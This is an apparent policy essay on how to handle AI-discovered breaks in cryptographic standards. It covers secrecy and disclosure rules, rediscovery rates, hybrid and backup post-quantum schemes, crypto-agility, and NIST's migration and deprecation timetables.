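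Some authors took part for several years, but the arrangement depended on the field being small and mostly American, and it faded as the field grew. Compulsory secrecy worked even less well across borders. In 1987 the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered three Israeli researchers to keep secret an identification method they had already presented at conferences. The office soon withdrew the order, but foreign cryptographers who now fear losing access to their own work can cite it as a precedent.

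Dual_EC_DRBG did more damage to trust because the NSA itself had promoted the weakness. NIST published this random number generator in 2006 with two fixed constants whose origin it did not explain. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have known a secret relation between them. With that relation, they could predict the generator's future output, including keys, from a small sample. NIST still left the generator in its standard until after the Snowden leaks in 2013.

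The weakness later became useful to people other than those who had created it. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used the generator in some firewalls, and in 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorized changes in their code. Researchers then established that someone had replaced one of the generator's constants. Whoever did this could probably decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls.

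### How the US government weighs secrecy

The US government already has a procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies considers newly discovered flaws and decides whether to tell the vendor. The White House published its charter in 2017. The board has to weigh:

- how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, and whether users could protect themselves
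- how likely it is that adversaries will find the flaw
- how useful the flaw is for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations
- how its decision would affect US companies and relations with other countries if it became known.

Under the charter, disclosure is the expected outcome in the great majority of cases, and the record partly supports this. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how long it had held those flaws or whether it had used them before disclosing them. The government later revealed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had retained.

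The process has other gaps. The government can exempt flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or contractors. The NSA acts as the board's secretariat despite its obvious interest in the outcome, and Soghoian describes the scales as "tilted". The charter also makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in cryptography that it has approved. A president can change the charter because Congress did not write it.

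This process is poorly suited to mathematical flaws. Ordinarily, the government tells a vendor, who fixes the product before many people learn of the flaw. But a standard has no single vendor, and telling everyone who needs to act is almost the same as publishing. The Commerce Department has a seat on the board and can speak for NIST, but independent cryptographers and foreign standards bodies have no seat. Neither the NSA nor the companies mentioned the board in their December statements.

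Theft can also undo a decision to keep a break secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack on Windows that the NSA had reportedly kept for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it, and in May criminals used the attack to spread WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. If someone stole a practical break of a deployed standard, users would need much more than a month to protect themselves.

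### How long a secret lasts

Withholding a flaw protects users only until someone else finds it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied more than 200 software flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a secret stockpile each year. At that rate, others have about a 16% chance of finding a given flaw within three years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also writing in 2017, estimated that people independently rediscovered 15% to 20% of the flaws in their sample within a year.

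AI could make rediscovery much more common. If a break is rediscovered once a year on average, at random times, the chance that it stays secret for three years is about 5%.

| Time kept secret | 5.7% chance each year | 20% chance each year | One rediscovery a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 1 year | 6% | 20% | 63% |
| 3 years | 16% | 49% | 95% |
| 9 years | 41% | 87% | over 99% |

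Before AI, some cryptographic discoveries stayed secret for years. Differential cryptanalysis was kept secret for about sixteen years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors did. The low rate in the first column seems reasonable for that period, when few people worked on cryptography.

The events of 2026 point toward a higher rate. Mureau and Pellet-Mary had a weaker attack of the same kind on HAWK within two months of Anthropic's private report to HAWK's designers. Two companies then separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography in what they call "recent months", but they do not say in their joint statement that they found the same ones. If they found different ones, the episode shows that AI is finding more flaws but gives little evidence of how long any one would stay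 secret.

Even if both companies found the same flaw, a single case would give only a rough estimate of the rate of rediscovery. If the second company found it six months after the first, the natural estimate would be two rediscoveries a year, but the observation would be statistically consistent with anything from one every 20 years to seven a year. The NSA presumably knows whether the findings overlap and how far apart in time they were, so it could make a much better estimate than anyone outside.

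The pauses may have slowed rediscovery at the American companies while leaving other laboratories free to continue. One Reuters source said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. A laboratory 90 days behind would not necessarily find the same flaw 90 days later, because it would also have to look in the right place and spend enough on computing, but the public warning has given it a reason to look. For a flaw that a current model has found, it therefore seems safer to plan for one rediscovery a year than for 5.7%, though nobody has measured the rate.

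An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a deployed standard has a practical break, users replace it at a steady pace over five years once warned, and anyone else who finds the break attacks everyone who has not yet switched. The table gives the average time a system would be open to attack.

| Policy | 5.7% chance each year | One rediscovery a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
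| Warn users now but withhold the method | 0.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Say nothing for three years, then warn users and withhold the method | 0.8 years | 4.5 years |

An early warning is the best option whether rediscovery is slow or fast. If it is slow, keeping the method secret is very valuable. If it is fast, withholding the method still helps, but three years of complete silence is much worse than publishing everything immediately, because users lose three years they could have used to switch.

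A warning may encourage others to search, but delaying it only postpones that search. If the slow rate applies until users hear the warning and the fast rate applies afterwards, an immediate warning would leave the average system open for 1.7 years, and waiting three years would leave it open for about 2.1. Waiting could still be right if users could prepare quietly in the meantime, or if the finder needed a few weeks to make sure the attack worked.

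### Comparing disclosure rules

| Rule | If others may soon find the flaw | While users are switching | Reviewers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | users hear at the same time as attackers | everyone who has not switched is exposed | can check the attack at once |
| Fixed deadline | works if the deadline comes first | a short deadline leaves most users exposed | can check it, but late |
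| Notice without the method | users start switching early | protection lasts as long as the secret | can act but cannot check |
| Escrow with a neutral body | a second report reveals that the secret is failing | the body can adjust the date | can check it if the body includes them |
| Government first look | officials may not know of finds abroad | sensitive systems can switch first | depend on what the government shares |

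Immediate publication suits breaks of candidate algorithms and breaks that are still far from practical. Immediately publishing a practical break of a deployed standard would give attackers a working method years before most users could respond.

A fixed deadline prevents a finder or a government from postponing publication forever. The usual 90 days would protect few users of a mathematical standard, but at the faster rate of discovery, someone else would almost certainly find the attack before a five-year deadline. The deadline would probably have to depend on how much computation the attack takes and how many people could repeat it. That would make the deadline somewhat more complicated and therefore easier to manipulate.

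The best precedent for announcing a break while withholding the method involves MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had already shown to be weak. In December 2008 an international team announced that it had used about 200 game consoles to forge a certificate that let it impersonate almost any secure website. The team warned browser makers beforehand and kept its improved method secret for several months. The company whose certificates it had exploited stopped signing with MD5 within hours. Microsoft overlooked one of its own services that still used MD5, and in 2012 investigators discovered that a spying program called Flame had used a forged Microsoft certificate. Marc Stevens, a member of the 2008 team, found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. The notice protected those who acted on it, but withholding the method did not stop a capable attacker from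 developing another.

In December 2026 the US agencies also gave notice without disclosing the method, but they did not say which standards were weak. Naming them would help both users and attackers. The case for withholding the names is stronger than usual here because the agencies wanted organizations to move to the post-quantum standards in any case. That case weakens as more people learn the names through briefings, because users without access to the briefings then know less than a growing number of possible attackers.

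Under escrow, a finder would deposit a full account of the attack with a neutral body, which would check it, advise on the warning and publish the method on an agreed date. The finder could prove priority by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the report. Someone guessed the title behind the fingerprint that Charles Hoskinson posted in November, so the finder should add a long random string to the report before computing the fingerprint. If a second laboratory deposited the same flaw, the body would know that others were finding it and could bring the date forward. After several years, the body could also use its records to measure how fast AI systems rediscover each other's findings, which has not yet been measured.

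CIRG is the nearest thing to such a body, but a collection of practical breaks would be a major target for spies, and a volunteer group is poorly equipped to protect it. Members could reduce the risk by keeping each report offline and splitting its decryption key so that several members in different countries would have to cooperate to read it. Governments might still order members under their jurisdiction to hand over their shares of the key or stay silent.

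Telling the government about a break first lets officials warn hospitals, banks and the military in confidence. The United States may already be moving toward a limited version of this. An executive order of June 2026 calls for stronger rules on how federal contractors disclose cryptographic weaknesses, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The rules might cover AI companies that sell to the government, though they may apply only to weaknesses in contractors' own products.

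If the United States insists on seeing findings first, other countries can do the same. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to its industry ministry within two days, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence services use the reports. A laboratory operating in several countries could have to give the same break to several intelligence agencies before telling the public. A first look is also easy to extend. An agency given 30 days to assess a finding can ask for another 30, and outsiders who have not seen the finding can't judge whether the request is reasonable.

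The least risky arrangement for a deployed standard would probably combine several of these rules. The finder would report to the government and to an independent international panel on the same day. Users would get a warning within weeks, and it would name the standard unless the panel agreed that naming it would do more harm than good. The attack method would stay secret until a default date, or until someone else found or began to exploit the flaw. The government could postpone that date only with the panel's agreement, and would have to give reasons each time.

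The NSA would have grounds to object, because the panel might include citizens of rival states and the government would be responsible for the damage if a member leaked the method. The NSA could insist on vetting members, which would make the panel safer but less independent. The government would also have to accept a limit on its own discretion, and Geo News reports no sign of such a limit in the proposals the NSA has shared with the companies.

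## How much efficiency should standards give up for insurance?

Users who learn only that some unnamed scheme is weak have to rely on protections they already have. Standards bodies can offer four kinds: larger security margins, approved schemes based on different mathematics, hybrids and crypto-agility. All require extra data, computing time or engineering work, and they guard against different failures.

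### Larger margins

The simplest protection is a bigger version of the same scheme. When two parties use ML-KEM, one sends a public key and the other replies with a ciphertext, a message that only the private key can unlock. Together they take 1,568 bytes in the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, and 3,136 bytes in the largest, ML-KEM-1024. Moving from category 1 to category 5 therefore doubles the data, which is a small burden for a laptop or a web server. CIRG advises users to choose the highest level each application can support, and the NSA already requires the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in national security systems.

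A larger margin helps against an attack that weakens a scheme without destroying it. Suppose a new attack cuts a quarter off the exponent in the number of operations needed to break a scheme. A scheme that took 2^128 operations to break would then take 2^96, or about 2,500 years on a supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second. A scheme that took 2^256 would take 2^192, which no computer could approach. The larger versions of Rainbow stayed out of practical reach of attack in 2022, but a larger version of SIKE gave almost no protection.

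A larger security margin can defeat a scheme's purpose, as it would have for HAWK. A HAWK-512 public key and signature together took 1,579 bytes, against 3,732 for ML-DSA-44. Moving up to HAWK-1024 after the attack would have raised HAWK's total to 3,661 bytes. Users would have relied on a newer and less studied problem to save 71 bytes, or less than 2%, over ML-DSA-44. ML-KEM has much more room to grow, since even its largest version needs less than a quarter of the data that the middle version of HQC does.

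Not every application has room for larger signatures. Regenscheid (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines*, gives satellite navigation and messages between vehicles as examples where even the present post-quantum signatures may be too large. A standard that offered only the biggest sizes might leave such systems on their old cryptography for longer.

### Schemes that rest on different mathematics

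If someone finds a fast attack on structured lattices in general, a larger ML-KEM key will be little help, and users will need a scheme that doesn't depend on such lattices. The table compares versions designed for category 3, using sizes from their published specifications.

| Scheme | Mathematics | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key establishment** | | | |
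| ML-KEM-768 | structured lattices | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| HQC, middle version | error-correcting codes | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | unstructured lattices | 15,632 | about 15,800 |
| Classic McEliece 460896 | error-correcting codes | 524,160 | 156 |
| **Signatures** | | | |
| ML-DSA-65 | structured lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | hash functions | 48 | 16,224 |
| SLH-DSA-192f | hash functions | 48 | 35,664 |

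If every connection used a new key, a million connections would transfer about 2.3 gigabytes with ML-KEM, 31 with FrodoKEM and 524 with Classic McEliece. Delay can matter more than volume. A computer opening a connection typically sends about 14,600 bytes before it waits for an acknowledgment, so a FrodoKEM-976 key can add a round trip. ML-KEM has had smaller problems with message size. In the thread under Moody's *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), Loganaden Velvindron pointed out that some network equipment cannot correctly read the larger opening messages of post-quantum connections.

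Classic McEliece does very badly by this measure, but its ciphertexts are tiny. If a user downloads a server's key once and keeps it, Classic McEliece uses less data in total than ML-KEM after about 560 messages. That could suit a company's private network, but not web browsing, where each connection uses a new key so that someone who steals one key can't read earlier sessions.

The best choice of signature scheme also depends on where it is used. A secure web connection typically carries about five signatures and two public keys. These would take about 20 kilobytes with ML-DSA-65 and 81 with SLH-DSA-192s. SLH-DSA-192s also signs slowly, and the faster 192f version has larger signatures. But a firmware update may need only one signature, so an extra 13 kilobytes hardly matters. Regenscheid calls SLH-DSA a conservative design because it relies on well-understood hash functions. That is especially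 valuable in a device whose signature check nobody can update. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an April 2026 draft of further SLH-DSA versions for keys that will sign only a limited number of messages, which allows smaller signatures.

The United States therefore already has an approved alternative to lattices for signatures. *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) highlights the lack of one for key establishment. NIST expects the HQC standard to appear around March 2027. Anthropic's lattice results make this gap look more serious. The company said the results had left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports.

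A published backup helps users only if their products support it. By March 2026, NIST's testing program had validated 91 implementations of ML-KEM and 81 of ML-DSA, but only 33 of SLH-DSA. If ML-DSA failed, many users' products wouldn't yet support SLH-DSA, the approved alternative. The makers of those products would then have to join a testing queue that CyberScoop reports is longer because of NIST's staff losses.

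The conservative designs are not immune to new attacks either. In August 2026, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun published the first relatively fast way to distinguish a Classic McEliece public key from random data. Keyfactor, a company that sells cryptographic products, says this has no immediate implications for the scheme's security. The reason to use different mathematics is therefore that two families are unlikely to fail together, even if neither is perfectly safe.

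FrodoKEM gives only part of this protection. It should survive an attack that exploits the structure of ML-KEM's lattices, but an attack on lattices in general could weaken both. HQC is a better backup against a general attack and needs less than half as much data as FrodoKEM, though cryptographers have studied it for less time than Classic McEliece.

### What a hybrid adds

A backup standard helps only after users switch to it, so it can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. A hybrid key establishment protects messages from the start. The two sides run two schemes, join the resulting secrets end to end and derive the final key from the combination, so an attacker needs both secrets to compute it.

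A hybrid helps less if its two schemes are likely to fail together. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing while the data must stay secret. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If a shared weakness means they always fail together, the chance is still 5%, the same as for one scheme.

| Chance of a flaw that breaks both schemes | Chance that each scheme fails | Chance that the hybrid fails |
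|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes the hybrid more than four times as likely to fail as it would be if its two halves failed independently. Shared flaws can also lie outside the mathematics. For example, both halves may take their secrets from the same random number generator, or the code that combines them may contain a mistake that exposes the final key.

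Most hybrids in use pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve scheme, which a large quantum computer would break. *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) cites a survey in which experts put the chance of such a computer within ten years at between 28% and 49%. If ML-KEM has an independent 5% chance of failing in that time, the chance that both schemes fail is about 1.4% to 2.5%, ignoring other ways the elliptic-curve scheme could fail. Pairing ML-KEM with a second post-quantum scheme that also has an independent 5% chance of failing would reduce this to 0.25%.

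The second pairing needs far more data. Combining ML-KEM-768 with X25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, adds 32 bytes in each direction, or about 3%. Adding HQC would make the exchange about seven times as large. Users who need only a few years of secrecy have little reason to accept that, but the archives of a hospital or an intelligence agency might justify it. Mattsson, replying to Moody's announcement of HQC, suggested that Ericsson might use all three kinds together. Membrey, whose company sells VPN connections with post-quantum encryption, likewise advises businesses to switch to the new encryption now but not to rely on it alone.

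In a hybrid signature scheme, the sender signs a message with two different algorithms, and the recipient must reject it unless both signatures are valid. If recipients accept either one, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker. Hybrid signatures are usually less urgent than hybrid key establishment, because a signature that authenticates a login has to be secure only at the moment of the login. Signatures on firmware and long-lived documents are exceptions because they have to stay secure for much longer.

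### The dispute over hybrids

CIRG encourages hybrids, but the NSA does not require them. PQShield's *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 and the Role of Quantum Safe Algorithms* explains that the agency is confident enough in the new schemes to use them alone, though it allows hybrids in specific cases. The NSA requires the largest versions of the schemes and relies on their security margins to guard against gradual progress in attacks. Its systems are therefore more exposed than hybrids would be if a scheme were suddenly broken, as SIKE was.

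The NSA and Britain's GCHQ argue that hybrids add complexity and give attackers more code to attack, perhaps without meaningfully improving security. This account comes from six3ro's essay *Quantum Shadows and Cryptographic Fault Lines*, which relies on Bernstein's analysis and wrongly suggests that the NSA bans hybrids. Bernstein considers the agencies' arguments vague and unquantified. He can also point out that the NSA asks for two independent layers of encryption in its program for protecting classified data with commercial products, for much the same reason that others want hybrids.

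NIST takes a position between them and leaves the choice of whether to use a hybrid to each application. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) accept that a hybrid can protect users from a flaw in either scheme's mathematics or software. But they warn that it costs more, adds complexity that can create security risks, and usually leads to a second transition when users drop the older scheme.

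An exchange on NIST's mailing list in November 2024 shows how the extra complexity can create problems that someone has to notice years in advance. NIST's rule for combining two secrets required the first to come from an approved scheme. Some web hybrids put the elliptic-curve secret first because that half already had certified software. Darren Johnson of Thales asked what would happen in 2035, when NIST planned to stop approving elliptic curves. The hybrids would be just as secure but might no longer comply. Russ Housley warned that this would force every implementer to change software that already worked. Andrew Regenscheid of NIST had confirmed the previous day that properly designed hybrids would remain acceptable after 2035, so only the order of the secrets was still a problem. A rule that accepted either order would solve it.

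In the same thread, Mike Gardiner objected that hybrids would bring exploitable bugs in return for only "a few years of utility". Mattsson thought the risk of bugs was a reason to use hybrids, and that Ericsson and most of its industry would use them everywhere. He expected the 2035 deadline to push companies into using the first post-quantum software available, much of which had severe errors or leaked secrets through its running time. Mattsson is more convincing on key establishment, where new post-quantum software is likely to have bugs and the older half of the hybrid has had decades of testing. Gardiner's objection is stronger where the code that combines the two halves is new.

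Huitema (2026) explains in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the IETF had already settled on hybrids for TLS. It was publishing the main one as a standard and had marked it as recommended. The dispute was only over whether to publish a second, informational document, which would describe how to use ML-KEM alone and carry no recommendation.

Lee (2026), in the same discussion, opposed publication because the hybrid adds so little data and less than a millisecond of computing time. Dukhovni (2026) replied that the document would simply give people who choose ML-KEM alone a stable specification to follow. After a call for comments that ended in November 2025, the working group's chairs found no consensus to publish the text as it stood. The largest group of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, but many wanted revisions, especially to the comparison with hybrids,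 and a small group opposed publication. The text still reached an IETF-wide call on 30 July 2026, after three calls in the working group and a series of appeals. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), publication would mainly help buyers whose rules require ML-KEM alone.

Opponents also say that hybrids slow adoption. Bernstein argues that recommending hybrids speeds it up, because organizations will switch sooner if a flaw in the new scheme can't make them worse off. Regenscheid's March 2026 survey of protocols suggests that both claims can be true. Hybrid key establishment had reached "broad adoption" in the current version of TLS, ahead of ML-KEM alone, and the same was true on a smaller scale in SSH, which administrators use to control remote machines. But TLS already supported post-quantum signatures alone, while its specifications for hybrid signatures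 were still drafts. The evidence supports using hybrids now for key establishment, which is urgent because attackers can record messages today and decrypt them later, and being more selective with signatures.

### What crypto-agility requires

Margins and hybrids reduce the chance that a break will expose users, and crypto-agility limits how long they stay exposed afterwards. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) adds the condition that the organization stay secure and keep operating while it switches algorithms.

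To replace a cryptographic scheme, an organization first needs a list of where it uses cryptography and who supplies each product. Its programs should call a shared cryptographic library instead of containing their own cryptographic code, so that one update can change many systems. Its protocols should identify the scheme in use and leave enough space for longer keys. It also needs to practice switching schemes, because a replacement that has never run in a real system is likely to fail somewhere.

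Otto reports that the NSA's December advisory gave the ease of replacing a scheme as much weight as its strength. Replacements may be needed repeatedly. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI will probably produce mathematical discoveries that "force us to change what we use in terms of cryptography". If he is right, an organization that makes a system agile does that work once and benefits at each replacement, whereas one that does not must redesign the system each time.

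Agility creates its own security problem, because a system that supports several schemes must agree with the other side on which to use, and an attacker may interfere with that agreement. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and servers into using weak keys that the software still supported only because of export rules from the 1990s. An agile system must therefore be able to remove old schemes as well as add new ones.

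The choice of scheme at purchase matters most for devices whose firmware signature checks can't be updated, because they can't switch to another scheme later. Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum schemes from 1 January 2027. For a satellite or a water pump that will run for twenty years, a conservative scheme such as SLH-DSA is better insurance than a plan to replace the scheme.

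### How long replacement takes

SHA-1 is a discouraging precedent because users were slow to abandon it even though a replacement was available. NIST had already approved the stronger SHA-2 hash functions when Wang and colleagues published their attack on SHA-1 in 2005. The following year NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, but it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Browsers accepted websites' SHA-1 certificates until around the beginning of 2017. In December 2022 NIST announced that it would end the remaining approved uses after 2030, 25 years after the first attack.

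The delay was partly reasonable, because the attack defeats some signatures but not every use of a hash function. For example, it did not break HMAC, which uses a hash function and a shared key to authenticate messages. But such exceptions are confusing. In November 2024, Mike Ounsworth asked on NIST's mailing list whether a table in its draft transition plan meant that he could "start using HMAC-SHA1 again".

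That 2024 draft, IR 8547, also sets out how NIST retires schemes. Users may keep using a *deprecated* scheme if they accept some risk. They may no longer use a *disallowed* scheme to protect anything new. *Legacy use* lets them read old data or check old signatures. The draft proposed deprecating the weakest approved sizes of RSA and elliptic-curve schemes after 2030 and disallowing all sizes after 2035.

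Gardiner objected within an hour that it would be odd to treat a scheme as fully acceptable until a few months before a ban. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) came out in its final version in October. It keeps 2035 as the final date and, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), deprecates every approved size after 2030.

| Who | What must change | Target |
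|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | their own systems, with critical ones sooner | first half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | full migration | 2029 |
| US agencies, most important systems | key establishment | end of 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | signatures | end of 2031 |
| Users of NIST standards generally | everything | end of 2035, now under revision |

The federal dates come from an executive order of June 2026, and *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) also lists the 2029 targets. They are ambitious compared with past transitions. Moody and colleagues wrote in the draft that a newly standardized algorithm can take 10 to 20 years to be fully integrated into working systems. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of 24 major agencies had fully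 addressed the three preparatory practices it examined, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). The gaps included system inventories, funding, expertise and testing plans.

Even so, the final timetable lasted only five weeks. On 3 December 2026, NIST told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also promised a revised, more aggressive deprecation timetable soon, as Soghoian reports.

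Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI said they had brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, which gives them less than seven months. Nobody yet knows whether they will meet this target. Even if they do, their speed will be weak evidence of how fast a hospital or an electricity company can move. The two laboratories employ many engineers and can update much of their software centrally, whereas a hospital has to wait for the makers of its scanners and pumps to update them.

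The usual way of planning a migration also works poorly for mathematical discoveries. Moody and colleagues use a rule called Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for X years and migration takes Y years, users are already late when X + Y exceeds Z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old scheme. People can estimate Z for quantum computers by watching the hardware improve, but a new attack found by AI may come without such warning, so shortening migration becomes more valuable.

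### Review after a standard is published

NIST already reviews its cryptographic publications about every five years, and it announced SHA-1's final date in the same year it began such a review of its hash standard. It can also act between reviews. In September 2025 it announced plans to revise its publication on random number generators again, which once contained Dual_EC_DRBG, to reflect advances in research. But a five-year cycle is slow when an AI system can develop an attack in 60 hours. Ounsworth also noticed that the 2024 draft gave NIST no way to bring its dates forward if quantum computers improved faster than expected. NIST is now bringing those dates forward without having said in advance what would justify doing so.

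A standing review would repeat AI searches on approved schemes as models improve, with triggers that everyone knew beforehand. The thresholds here are only examples:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A confirmed attack brings an approved size below its claimed security level | **Warning:** publish an assessment within a month and recommend larger sizes or a hybrid |
| The estimated work falls below 2^112 | **Deprecation:** stop approving new products that rely on the scheme alone |
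| An attack is practical, or soon will be | **Withdrawal:** allow legacy use only, with separate deadlines for different kinds of system |

Under these rules, SHA-1 would have reached the second stage in 2005 and the third by 2017 at the latest. If HAWK-512 had been an approved standard, the estimate of 2^108 would have led to its deprecation. Anthropic's quantum attack on lattices would not have triggered any stage, because it needs more work than older attacks at the sizes in use. This may seem too relaxed, because CIRG expects the attack to improve. NIST could add an earlier stage that requires it to finish a backup when someone finds a new line of attack, even if that attack is not yet useful.

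Triggers for deprecation would still require judgment. Security estimates for HAWK-512 ranged from 2^81 to 2^108, depending on the assumptions, so NIST would have to choose how to calculate them before any dispute arose. If the attack were secret, deprecating the scheme would reveal that it was weak.

The strongest objection to fast triggers is that hurried changes also do damage, as Soghoian warned in December. That month, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, asked organizations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

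An invented example shows when rushing a migration is worthwhile. An organization has 1,000 systems. A planned migration takes five years and causes serious outages in 1% of them, while a rushed one takes a year and causes outages in 6%. Rushing therefore causes 50 more outages, but the average system switches two years sooner. If a breach of one system does as much harm as an outage, rushing is worthwhile only if the chance of attackers using a break is above about 2.5% a year. If a breach does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 0.25%.

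The right speed therefore differs between systems, even within one organization. A server that carries diplomatic messages should switch quickly, since a breach would do great harm and the operator can reverse a failed update. The controls of a power station may need months of testing first, during which the operator can isolate them from outside networks. A single withdrawal date for both would be too late for the server or too early for the power station. NIST's revised timetable would be more useful if NIST set each date by the harm a breach could cause and the difficulty of replacement, and said which new findings would change it.
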